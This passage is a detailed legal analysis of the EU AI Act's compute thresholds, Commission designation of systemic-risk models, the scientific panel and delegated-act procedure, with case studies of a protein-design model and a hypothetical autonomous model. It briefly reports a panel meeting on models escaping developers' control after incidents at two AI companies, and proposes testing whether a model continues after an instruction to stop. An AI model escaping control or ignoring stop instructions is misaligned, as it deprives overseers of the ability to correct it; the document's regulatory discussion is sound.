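The Commission also set two figures of its own in its guidelines. One is 10^23 FLOP, the training compute at which the lower tier begins. This is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission chose this indicator because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model contains no number. The indicator also covers models that turn text into images or video.

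The compute threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. For this lower threshold, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. This excludes compute used to generate synthetic data, which can matter a great deal for the 10^25 FLOP systemic-risk threshold.

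The consultation draft put the indicator at 10^22, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission raised it tenfold within three months, without a delegated act. It had decided that some of its smaller example models, which academic and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, were not typical of what the Act should cover.

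A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's supervised fine-tuning of the model took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of pre-training. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original's training compute, the limit is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for upper-tier models and 3.3 × 10^22 for the rest. For Llama, a company without Meta's figures would therefore face a limit about a quarter as high as a company that had them. Anyone who exceeds the limit with an upper-tier model also takes on the upper-tier duties, though the Commission expects few modifications to exceed the limit at present.

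On 1 May 2026, the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still listed only the version of 18 July 2025. The Commission has reserved the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines, and it expects the list of excluded compute to change as the technology does.

### Which legal form a counting rule needs

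Guidelines are quick to change because Parliament and the Council have no right to object to them, but they do not bind providers.

Article 53(5) of the Act provides a more formal route. It empowers the Commission to set measurement and calculation methods by delegated act, so that providers' technical documentation, including the compute used for training, is comparable and verifiable. A delegated act would bind every provider, and Parliament or the Council could block it. However, Article 53(5) concerns documentation and does not expressly extend these methods to the threshold in Article 51.

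In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (September 2025), the EU's General Court dealt with a similar choice under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms. The Commission charges very large platforms an annual supervisory fee, which must be proportionate to their average monthly users in the EU. For the 2023 fee, the Commission distrusted the platforms' own figures, which they had calculated in different ways. It used data from two outside firms and a common counting method, which it attached to the implementing decision setting each platform's fee. TikTok challenged the decision setting its fee.

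The judges accepted that the Commission could use a common method. They annulled the decision because the method was in the wrong kind of act. The DSA requires the Commission to set out the "detailed methodology" for the fee in a delegated act, and its delegated act named only the possible sources of user figures. The court called the user count "an essential and indispensable element" of the fee, so the method for it belonged in the delegated act too. (The phrase describes part of a calculation. It does not mean the "essential elements" of a law, which only the legislature may decide.)

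The Commission had argued that the annex merely explained its reasoning. The General Court found that the annex's content and length showed it was a general document meant for all providers. The Commission also argued that a delegated act would be counter-productive because it would have to update a detailed method from year to year. The court rejected this too, partly because the DSA's preamble gives market and technical change as the reason for using delegated acts. By attaching the method to individual decisions, the Commission had avoided the scrutiny that delegated acts receive.

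Meta won its parallel case over the fees for Facebook and Instagram on the same ground (eucrim, *Case T-055/24*). The court kept the TikTok decision in effect for up to 12 months after the judgment becomes final so that the Commission could fix the defect. A spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2025) that the Commission would adopt a delegated act.

The court interpreted a different law, so any conclusion from these rulings about the AI Act is an inference. But the two cases are closely similar. In both laws, duties depend on a calculated quantity, the legislature provided for delegated acts on methodology, and the Commission put general counting rules elsewhere. The Commission's argument about yearly updates is also the one it would most naturally make for compute.

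The differences favour the Commission. The DSA requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts on the fee ("shall adopt"), while Article 53(5) of the AI Act only allows it to adopt them. TikTok faced a binding decision based on the disputed method, whereas an AI provider can depart from the guidelines and defend its own count. A court might also decide whether discarded samples count by interpreting the words "used for its training" itself, without requiring a delegated act.

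Most likely, the Commission can use guidelines to explain and revise its reading of the Act, but takes a legal risk if it treats the annex as binding. It would face that risk if it fined the developer in the example for failing to notify, and the rule on discarded samples was its only basis for the total of 1.06 × 10^25. Putting that rule in a delegated act would make it much safer legally, if a court accepted that Article 53(5) covers the threshold as well as documentation.

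Such a case would test only the rules that bring models into the systemic-risk tier. Few companies have a reason to challenge a rule that keeps models out, such as the exemption for public synthetic data. Yet that exemption is harder to reconcile with a recital that lists synthetic data generation without exception.

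## Designation of a model by Commission decision

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk by individual decision, even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP under every counting rule. Article 51(1)(b) allows this when the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of models with high-impact capabilities.

Such a designation binds one provider, while a delegated act that moves the threshold changes the rule for all of them. If the Commission is worried about a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, it can designate that model and leave others trained with the same amount of compute in the lower tier. Alternatively, it can lower the threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but this would also bring in models that raise no concern. Parliament and the Council can block the new threshold but not the designation. However, the Commission has to justify a designation with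 facts about the particular model, which the provider can contest in court.

Under *Recital 111* of the Act, individual Commission decisions complement the threshold and should be based on an "overall assessment" of the criteria in Annex XIII.

### From suspicion to decision

The Commission can open a case on its own initiative, for instance after AI Office staff have tested a model. The scientific panel, a group of outside experts, can also prompt one by sending the AI Office a qualified alert under Article 90. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel needs reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or that it meets the conditions for the upper tier. The alert must include the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

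Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete risk as a route to designation. This is odd, since an alert that a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier would seem the more natural trigger. The mismatch probably has little effect, because the Commission can treat any alert as information and then act on its own initiative.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the AI Office two weeks from receiving a complete alert to either launch measures under Articles 91 to 93 or close the alert. Those articles allow the Commission to demand documents, evaluate a model and order corrective steps. If the Office asks the panel for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it.

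Designation is not on that list of measures because it is based on Article 52. An alert about a model's classification would therefore probably lead first to a request for information and only later, if at all, to a designation. The two-week limit applies to the Office's first response, but neither the Act nor the implementing regulation sets a deadline for the designation decision.

The AI Office prepares the case under the Annex XIII criteria, and the Commission adopts the decision. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles the provider to be heard before the decision and to receive reasons for it. Once the decision takes effect, the provider must meet the duties for models with systemic risk.

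A provider that disagrees can challenge the designation in the EU's General Court and appeal from there to the Court of Justice on points of law. It has two months from notification to bring the challenge, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. The provider's duties continue in the meantime unless the court suspends them. In technically complex cases, EU judges usually check whether the Commission followed the procedure, got its facts right and avoided manifest errors, without repeating the technical assessment.

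Article 52(5), in the European Commission's text, also lets the provider request a reassessment once six months have passed since the decision. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". The Commission only has to take the request into account, and "may decide" to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

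The two remedies suit different complaints. If the Commission notifies a designation on 1 March, the provider has until 11 May to sue and can request reassessment from 1 September. An argument that the Commission misread the test results in February should be made in court. By September it is too old to count as a new reason for reassessment, so a provider that misses the May deadline may never be able to raise it. A better ground for reassessment would be that rivals have released much stronger models since the designation.

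Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The list must include models above the threshold as well as designated ones.

### The scientific panel

The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, ten months after the duties on general-purpose models began to apply. The implementing regulation allows at most 60 members, and the Commission's web page *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60. Members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. The other members include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models.

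The Commission must appoint one to three nationals of each country in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), if suitable candidates apply. At least four-fifths of the members must come from this area, and 49 of the current 60 do. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

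These rules protect the panel from companies more than from the Commission, which picks the members and appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre supply the panel's secretariat. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* identifies the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser as Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and one of the panel's members has the same name.

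An alert needs the support of a simple majority of all members, not just those who vote. With 60 members, that means 31 votes, so an alert with 30 votes in favour fails even if only 40 members vote. The panel's rules of procedure may allow voting by silence, which counts members who do not object as agreeing and would make a majority much easier to reach.

The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. A rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, makes the request with the backing of at least a third of the members, or 20 of 60. The AI Office can refuse the request if it finds it unnecessary or disproportionate. If the Office agrees to the request, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task see the answers. The other members would then have to vote on an alert without seeing some of the evidence behind it.

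Members may start work on an alert at any time without the AI Office's permission, but the implementing regulation provides payment only for rapporteurs and contributors on tasks that the Office has requested. The early-warning system therefore gives experts a weak incentive to raise an alert on their own initiative, because they would apparently investigate the model unpaid and then have to persuade 30 colleagues, most of whom have full-time jobs elsewhere.

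### Staff, information requests and the record so far

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Of these, 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. The Commission had proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that with only about 35 people on enforcement, the Office should concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models.

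That advice makes sense for enforcement, but it would leave few people to look for designation candidates. The most capable models are mostly above the compute threshold already, so the models worth designating are, almost by definition, less obvious. Someone has to find and test them before the Commission can write a decision that survives a court challenge.

The AI Office first used its new investigatory powers in August 2026, when it sent requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which fell on the weekend when Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen posted about them. One group of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released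 models, and the other covered copyright and missing summaries of training data.

According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), the Commission said on 1 September that it had written to more than thirty companies, which it declined to name. Boursorama gives that number for all the requests, while Mondaq gives it for the copyright group alone. Both accounts describe questions about how providers comply with their duties, and neither mentions an inquiry into whether any model should change tier.

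The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control, after incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to the two companies. At its meeting on 23 November, members were still deciding the scope of their first projects, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

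Neither that account nor the Commission's page on the panel mentions a qualified alert or a designation, and the Commission does not appear to have published the list that Article 52(6) requires. This is stronger evidence that no model has been designated than that no alert has been issued. A designated model would have to go on the list, and its provider would have reason to object publicly. But the implementing regulation does not expressly require the panel to publish its alerts, so the AI Office could have received one and closed it without the public knowing.

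A lack of designations does not easily explain why the Commission has not published its list of models with systemic risk. Providers have had to notify the Commission of models above the threshold since August 2025, so there should be models to list. Article 52(6) sets no publication date, which gives the Commission a formal excuse, but without the list, companies that build on these models have to guess which ones are classified as having systemic risk.

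### The seven criteria

Annex XIII, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces, requires the Commission to take seven criteria into account:

- **(a) Parameters.** Their number, though the annex does not specify whether a mixture-of-experts model counts with all of them or only those active for each token, which can differ twentyfold.
- **(b) Data.** The quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens. Size is easy to count, but quality has no agreed unit.
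- **(c) Training compute.** The number of FLOP, or substitutes such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of the training.
- **(d) Inputs and outputs.** Whether the model handles text, images or several kinds of data, how it compares with the state of the art for each kind, and whether it works with special types such as biological sequences.
- **(e) Tested capabilities.** Results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use.
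- **(f) Reach in the market.** Whether the model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach. The law presumes this once the model is available to at least 10 000 registered business users established in the Union.
- **(g) End users.** The number of registered end users, with no figure attached.

The annex doesn't weight the criteria or set a minimum score. The Commission could designate a small model with exceptional test results, or a large one with ordinary results and millions of users, provided it can explain why the criteria, taken together, show that the model is equivalent to frontier models.

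Under the final Act, a model that reaches 10 000 business users is only presumed to have a high market impact, which is one of seven criteria for designation. Its classification does not change until the Commission decides otherwise. In the Spanish Presidency's draft of November 2023, the figure was a second threshold.

A model that corrects spelling and drafts short emails would satisfy criterion (f) if 12 000 European firms were registered users. The Commission would still have to show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which this model lacks. Even if the Commission cited the words "or an impact", a court would probably expect it to identify a danger that wide use makes worse, rather than rely on reach alone.

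Ten thousand is also low for a market with tens of millions of businesses, so a moderately successful product could reach it. Business users are also hard to count. If a software company builds a model into its accounting program and sells the program to 9 000 firms, the model has either one business user or about 9 000, depending on whether indirect customers count. A provider that lets anyone download its model may have no registered users, even if many firms run it. In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre released six outside studies on classifying models, one of which, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk*, is entirely about this criterion.

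### ESM3, a model that designs proteins

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed published argument for designating a particular model below the threshold. ESM3 is a family of models from the company EvolutionaryScale that work with proteins much as language models work with text. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional shape or its biological function, and the model fills in the rest, so researchers can screen thousands of designs on a computer before making any in a laboratory.

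The family has versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, but the larger two run only on the company's servers, with safety filters.

Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intent to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning the agent into a weapon. They point out that criterion (d) expressly mentions biological sequences, and that the Act's preamble lists lower barriers to biological weapons as a systemic risk. On criterion (e), they cite published research that presents ESM3 as a frontier model for protein design.

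Despite this, they conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way, because the Commission can only designate a *general-purpose* model. Such a model must have "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. ESM3 can generate sequences, predict structures and annotate functions, but all of these tasks concern proteins. The Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language as an indicator of generality, and list models of weather or physical systems as examples that are not general-purpose.

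Qureshi and colleagues reply that the guidelines are not binding and that the Act doesn't specify whether variety within one field is enough. The preamble gives their argument some support, since it treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and are trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision (learning to predict hidden parts of the data). But it then gives models that produce text, audio, images or video as the typical case. If variety within one field were enough, a weather model that forecasts rain, wind and floods would also qualify, and the word "general" would exclude very few models.

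They suggest that the Commission adopt the broader reading, designate ESM3 and preferably revise the guidelines soon afterwards. Revising the guidelines first would be safer, because the Court of Justice has held that an EU institution may breach the principle of equal treatment if it departs from its own published guidelines without good reason. EvolutionaryScale's lawyers would surely make this argument.

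There is also a problem with the compute figure. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version, trained on 771 billion tokens. The standard formula gives a very different result:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

The published figure of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP is almost certainly for the largest model, which has 98 billion parameters. The formula gives 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP for one pass of that model through its training data, so it would reach the published figure in between two and three passes. The small model would need about 165 passes.

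This weakens the case considerably. Qureshi and colleagues stress the danger that anyone can download and run the model, but that is true only of the small version, which probably falls below even the 10^23 FLOP indicator for general-purpose models. EvolutionaryScale keeps the version trained with a tenth of the threshold's compute behind filters. The Commission would have to choose which of the two to designate and argue for designating that one.

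Experts also disagree about the risk itself. Peppin and others found in 2025 that current biological tools were unlikely to add much to real-world risk. Qureshi and colleagues, who cite this finding, respond that making several steps easier raises an attacker's overall chance of success, even if no single step becomes trivial. Their argument is reasonable in principle, but they concede that their ratings are subjective and untested, and that their seven steps combine the hardest practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and avoiding detection, into one. A designation based on this evidence alone would be difficult to defend in court.

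Even a successful designation would come late for the open version. EvolutionaryScale would have to assess and mitigate risks from then on, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded. The strongest reason to act would be the next model of this kind, and Qureshi and colleagues' other proposal fits that purpose better. They would amend Article 51 to let the Commission designate models under Annex XIII whether or not they are general-purpose, which would require a new law from Parliament and the Council.

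### A model that acts on its own

A model that is dangerous because of its autonomy presents nearly the opposite difficulty. A hypothetical language model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP has less knowledge than the leading models and produces worse prose, but its developer has trained it intensively to pursue a goal for hours, write and run programs, use a web browser and recover from its mistakes. It is clearly general-purpose. In its published answers to common questions, the European Commission writes that a model's level of autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation, and refers to criterion (e). It also describes its thinking about AI agents as preliminary.

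The developer's best objection is that tools belong to a product and not to the model inside it. A model cannot operate a computer until somebody connects it to one. If a customer gives it access to a company's servers and payment accounts, the developer can argue that the customer created the danger and that designation would put the burden on the wrong company, since the Act has separate rules for AI systems.

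That argument is persuasive for a weak model with reckless permissions, but less so for a model whose training made it good at using whatever tools it gets. Thousands of customers can connect a model to a browser in an afternoon, but few could train it to use tools so persistently. The model keeps this capability wherever it is deployed, and only the provider can test for it before release. Criterion (e) also lists "tools" and autonomy among the things to consider about a model.

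Autonomy is harder to measure than knowledge because results depend on the surrounding software, which controls how the model plans, what it remembers and how often it may retry. An elaborate setup could make a mediocre model look highly capable, so the Commission would have to test all the models under the same conditions, as would a provider rebutting the presumption. The Commission should also repeat each task often enough to separate skill from luck, and include tasks that matter for systemic risk, such as breaking into a practice network or continuing after an instruction to stop.

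If the model matches the frontier models on the autonomy tasks but trails them in everything else, its developer would say that it does not "match or exceed" the most advanced models overall. The Commission could answer that Article 51(1)(b) requires equivalent capabilities or impact, and that autonomy makes many of the gravest risks possible. The Commission has the better argument on these facts. Its case is also considerably stronger than the one for ESM3, because it would have test results instead of a chain of plausible steps. If the model also trailed on the autonomy tasks, tool use alone should not be enough for designation, because many ordinary models could use tools by 2026.

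### Changing the criteria themselves

Article 52(4) also allows the Commission to amend Annex XIII by delegated act "by specifying and updating the criteria". Parliament and the Council can object to such an act, as they can to a change in the threshold. But the Commission has a duty to revise only the threshold, not the annex.

The Commission could use this power to settle several of the open questions. It could raise the figure of 10 000 business users or state whether indirect customers count. It could also name a standard test for autonomy under criterion (e), so that developers would know in advance what to measure. It probably could not add a new criterion, such as the ease of removing a model's safeguards, because "specifying and updating" suggests work on the existing criteria.

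A new annex would not by itself move any model into the tier, because the Commission would still have to adopt a decision for each one. It also would not help the Commission designate ESM3. The Commission could add a detailed threshold for biological sequences to criterion (d), but the annex applies only to general-purpose models, and the Commission cannot use this power to change their definition in Article 3.

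An amendment could, however, help a provider whose model the Commission had already designated. Reassessment applies the Annex XIII criteria and requires reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission had relied on a model's 15 000 business users and later raised the Annex XIII figure for business users to 50 000, the provider would have a good argument that the change was a new reason.

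## What a delegated act may change and who can stop it

The Commission can change the compute threshold and the criteria in Annex XIII only by delegated act. The Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in December 2009, introduced this kind of act. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), Parliament and the Council can empower the Commission to supplement or amend "certain non-essential elements" of a law. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power.

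A delegated act raising the threshold would replace the number in the AI Act itself. Article 51(2) would then read, for example, "greater than 10^26", and providers and courts would apply it as if Parliament and the Council had written it. Implementing acts under Article 291 TFEU cannot do this because they only set uniform conditions for applying a law, and guidelines have even less force.

| | Delegated act | Implementing act | Guidelines |
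|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Amends or supplements the law | Sets uniform conditions for applying it | Explain the Commission's reading of it |
| Example | A new compute threshold | The rules on the scientific panel | The annex on counting compute |
| Member states | Experts advise, and the Council can veto the finished act | National representatives vote on the draft | No vote |
| Parliament | Can veto the finished act | Can object, without binding effect | No vote |
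| Binding on providers | Yes | Yes | No |

Governments have more influence over the details of an implementing act than over those of a delegated act. According to Yordanova and Zhelyazkova (2019), member states can amend an implementing act beforehand, but their only formal control over a delegated act is a veto afterwards. Their later article, *Delegating legislative powers to the European Commission*, calls that veto "a nuclear option".

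Parliament can stop a delegated act by objecting to it, but its objection to an implementing measure can only make the Commission reconsider. The European Parliament's *Results of votes* (2024), the minutes for 24 April 2024, lists an objection of each kind, one to a delegated act on nanomaterials in food and the other to an implementing measure on recycled plastic in drinks bottles.

### The conditions in Article 97

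The consolidated text of the AI Act in the European Commission's *Article 97* gives the Commission power over the threshold for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the period ends, by about the end of October 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the period ends, by about the end of April 2029.

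Either institution can also revoke the power at any time, including for the threshold alone. Revocation takes effect the day after the decision is published, or on a later date set in the decision, and existing delegated acts stay in force. If Parliament revoked the power after the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26, the threshold would stay at 10^26, and the Commission could then only propose a new law to change it.

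Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts chosen by each member state, who advise but do not vote. Article 97 does not mention the scientific panel, although the Act's preamble says the AI Office should consult scientists, industry and civil society about adjusting the threshold.

Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, it notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time. They have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection from either stops the act. If both say early that they will not object, the act can take effect sooner.

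Neither Parliament nor the Council can amend a delegated act. If the Commission chose 10^26 and most members of Parliament wanted 3 × 10^25, they would have to accept the Commission's figure or keep the current 10^25. They could tell the Commission during drafting which number they would accept.

### A timeline for raising the threshold to 10^26

Suppose the Commission begins consulting on a draft in February 2027 and needs three months to finish it. Article 97 sets no time limit for this stage. The objection periods determine the later dates.

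| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The Commission sends a draft to the national experts and opens four weeks of public comment |
| 3 May 2027 | It adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council |
| June 2027 | The act can take effect, if both institutions have declared that they will not object |
| 3 August 2027 | The normal objection period ends |
| 3 November 2027 | The objection period ends, if either institution has extended it |

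The process would take about six months, or nine with an extension, plus a few days or weeks for publication. The Commission controls how quickly it drafts the act, but it cannot shorten the objection period unless the European Parliament and the Council both agree.

Parliament has a quick procedure for giving that agreement, and its record of the sitting on 22 April 2024 shows an example. A committee recommended not opposing a delegated act, the committee chairs raised no objection, and the President announced the recommendation to the full Parliament. The recommendation would count as approved after 24 hours unless a political group or a minimum number of members objected, in which case Parliament would vote. This suits routine measures, but if a threshold were politically disputed, at least one group would probably demand a vote.

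Parliament's last plenary session before the summer break is usually in July, so members who received the act on 3 May would have about two months to organise an objection. They could ask for the extension to gain time.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold applies until the new act takes effect. A company that committed in June 2027 to a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would still have to notify the Commission within two weeks, even if everyone expected the higher threshold to apply by August.

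### The majorities, and how rarely they form

Parliament needs an absolute majority to veto a delegated act, and the Council needs a qualified majority (Kaeding and Stack, 2016, *A dearth of legislative vetoes*). An absolute majority in Parliament is more than half of all members, currently 361 of 720, so being absent has the same effect as voting against the objection.

The Council needs a larger majority to object than to pass ordinary laws, because it is not voting on a Commission proposal. At least 20 of the 27 governments must object, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy, which resisted strict rules for foundation models in 2023, together have nearly half of the EU's population. They could therefore prevent the Council from vetoing a higher threshold, even if all the other governments wanted to. They could not stop Parliament from vetoing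 it.

Kaeding and Stack counted the vetoes between 2006 and 2016, under both delegated acts and the older procedure that preceded them:

| | Delegated acts | Older procedure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Council | 2 | 12 | 14 |

Parliament reportedly vetoed less than 0.8% of its files and the Council 0.2%. Since their veto totals are almost the same, the percentages must have different bases, and the counts are the better guide. The seven vetoes of delegated acts also cover a shorter period than it appears from the table, because delegated acts did not exist before the Lisbon Treaty.

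Kaeding and Stack draw on research about the United States to give two reasons why vetoes are rare. First, a veto takes a lot of work, because supporters have to win over a committee and then the full house on a technical subject before the deadline. Second, the Commission prefers to avoid a public defeat, so it anticipates objections or negotiates before it adopts an act. On this account, the threat of a veto could influence the threshold even if no veto ever took place. The explanation is hard to test, however, because these negotiations usually take place off the record.

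Parliament's objection of April 2024 shows that a dispute about a number can lead a majority to object. Parltrack's *Definition of ‘engineered nanomaterials’* (2024) records 388 votes in favour, 188 against and 47 abstentions. The objection needed 353 votes, a majority of Parliament's 705 seats at the time rather than of the votes cast.

The Commission wanted to count a food ingredient as a nanomaterial only if at least 50% of its particles were below a certain size. According to Parltrack's summary of their resolution, Members of the European Parliament considered this figure scientifically unsound and cited the European Food Safety Authority's advice to consider a lower one, such as 10%. Like the AI Act's compute threshold of 10^25, the percentage determines which products face stricter rules, and experts disagree about where to set each. The objection blocked the 50% figure but did not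 replace it with 10%.

### What counts as an essential element

The EU courts can annul a delegated act even if Parliament and the Council did not object to it. The usual ground is that the Commission has changed an essential element of the law, which Article 290 reserves for the legislature.

The leading case, Parliament v Council (C-355/10), concerned rules for policing the EU's sea borders. The Council adopted them in 2010 under a power to add "non-essential" rules to the Schengen Borders Code, the EU's law on border control. They allowed border guards to stop, search and seize ships, and to hand over the people on board to a country outside the EU. The Court of Justice of the European Union annulled all of them in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2012).

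The judges defined essential provisions as those that require "political choices falling within the responsibilities of the European Union legislature". The legislature cannot make a provision non-essential just by calling it that, because courts must decide using objective factors and the features of the field concerned. In this case, making the rules involved weighing conflicting interests. The rules could also interfere with the sovereignty of other countries, and they affected fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature had to be involved.

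The court treated the part of the annex titled "guidelines" as binding, although the decision described it as non-binding, because every operational plan had to include those rules and officers had to follow the plan. The court also rejected the Council's argument that Parliament could not sue because it had not used its earlier chance to oppose the decision. EU institutions and member states can challenge an act without showing a particular interest, whatever position they took when it was adopted. Parliament could therefore let a new compute threshold pass without objecting and still ask the court to annul it.

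A dispute over vacuum cleaners was more directly about choosing a technical measure. A 2010 EU directive required labels to show buyers how much energy a product consumed "during use". The Commission's 2013 delegated act set out a test that used vacuum cleaners with empty dust containers. Dyson, which makes bagless vacuum cleaners, argued that an empty machine was not in normal use. The Commission replied that different laboratories could not reliably reproduce tests with dust.

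In *Judgment of the Court (Ninth Chamber) of 11 May 2017* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that information about consumption during use was an essential element of the directive (C-44/16 P). The Commission therefore had to choose a test that was as close as possible to real conditions, with some dust in the container, and that gave scientifically valid results. The Court sent the case back to the lower court.

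In *Dyson v Commission* (2018) (T-544/13 RENV), the General Court of the European Union then annulled the entire delegated act, because all the information on the label depended on the test. It added that if no valid test with dust existed, the Commission could have proposed changing the directive. The labels had by then been compulsory for more than four years, according to the court's press release, *Judgment in Case T-544/13 RENV Dyson Ltd v Commission* (2018).

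Dyson's case also shows that judges give the Commission wide discretion on complex technical questions, but first check for themselves whether it has stayed within its powers. They would probably review the Commission's choice between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 leniently, but would strictly review a claim that the new rule changed the basis of the tier.

### Four possible amendments

The Commission almost certainly has the power to raise the threshold to 10^26. The legislature singled out this number for amendment and explained why it might need to change. Raising it would also leave the rest of the system intact, since models above the new figure would still face the presumption and models below it could still enter the tier through their capabilities or by designation.

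The negotiators who chose 10^25 in 2023 also told the Commission to update it, so their more durable choice was to cover models that match the most advanced ones. The figure helps to identify those models. This holds even if, as an opponent could argue, 10^25 was a political bargain and the choice of number affects which companies bear the stricter duties.

Article 51(3) also does not forbid an amendment that covers fewer models. The legislature has written such a limit elsewhere. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Commission a new power to reduce overlaps between the AI Act and other product laws, and its preamble requires the Commission to ensure that the level of protection "is not reduced". No comparable phrase restricts changes to the compute threshold.

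A threshold of 10^28 would have the same form but possibly a very different effect. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of full speed, would need

10^28 ÷ (10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds,

or almost eight years. Larger clusters and faster chips would shorten this, but if no developer was training at anything near that scale, the presumption would cover no models at all. The Commission would have kept the sentence in Article 51(2) and removed its function. A court could annul the act because the new figure did not reflect the state of the art, or because it defeated an essential part of the system, as the test with empty dust containers had done. If the leading models of some later year really did use 10^28 FLOP, the same figure could be lawful.

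Article 51(3) does not seem to let the Commission replace compute with a capability score. It allows the Commission to "amend" thresholds and to "supplement" benchmarks and indicators. Suppose the Commission wanted to delete the FLOP figure and presume high-impact capabilities in any model that scored above 80 on a standard test. This would fit the purpose of the tier, but changing the unit seems to go beyond amending a threshold, and replacing one test with another goes beyond supplementing.

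The change would also affect when the duties begin. Unlike compute, a test score can't be known until there is a model to test. A provider could therefore train and use a very powerful model internally before anyone knew whether the presumption applied. Whether regulation should start before or after training looks like a political choice. The safer course would be to keep the compute threshold and add the test score as another indicator of high-impact capabilities, which the wording of Article 51(3) allows.

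Abolishing the presumption would require a new law. A delegated act can remove non-essential parts of a law, but deleting Article 51(2) would move the burden of proof from providers to the Commission and leave no threshold to update. The Commission would have to propose the change to Parliament and the Council, as the General Court told it to do in the Dyson case if it could not find a suitable test.

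The companies affected could also go to court. Dyson challenged the labelling rules directly because they applied to its products, and a developer brought into the upper tier by a lower threshold could try to do the same. If the threshold were raised, the companies released from duties would have no reason to sue, and a campaign group would struggle to show that the act directly concerned it. The more likely claimants would then be Parliament, the Council and the member states.

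### The negotiators' letter of March 2025

The doctrine of essential elements has already come up in a political dispute over the AI Act, though the dispute was about the code of practice, not the threshold. In March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen about a draft of the code. They were five sitting members of the European Parliament (including Brando Benifei, its lead negotiator), two former members, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the Spanish Presidency.

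The negotiators objected that the draft code of practice made it voluntary for providers in the upper tier to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights and "society as a whole". The negotiators said the voluntary approach "was never the intention" and called it undemocratic to narrow an agreed law through a code of practice. In a footnote, they quoted the passage from Parliament v Council that reserves essential rules for the legislature.

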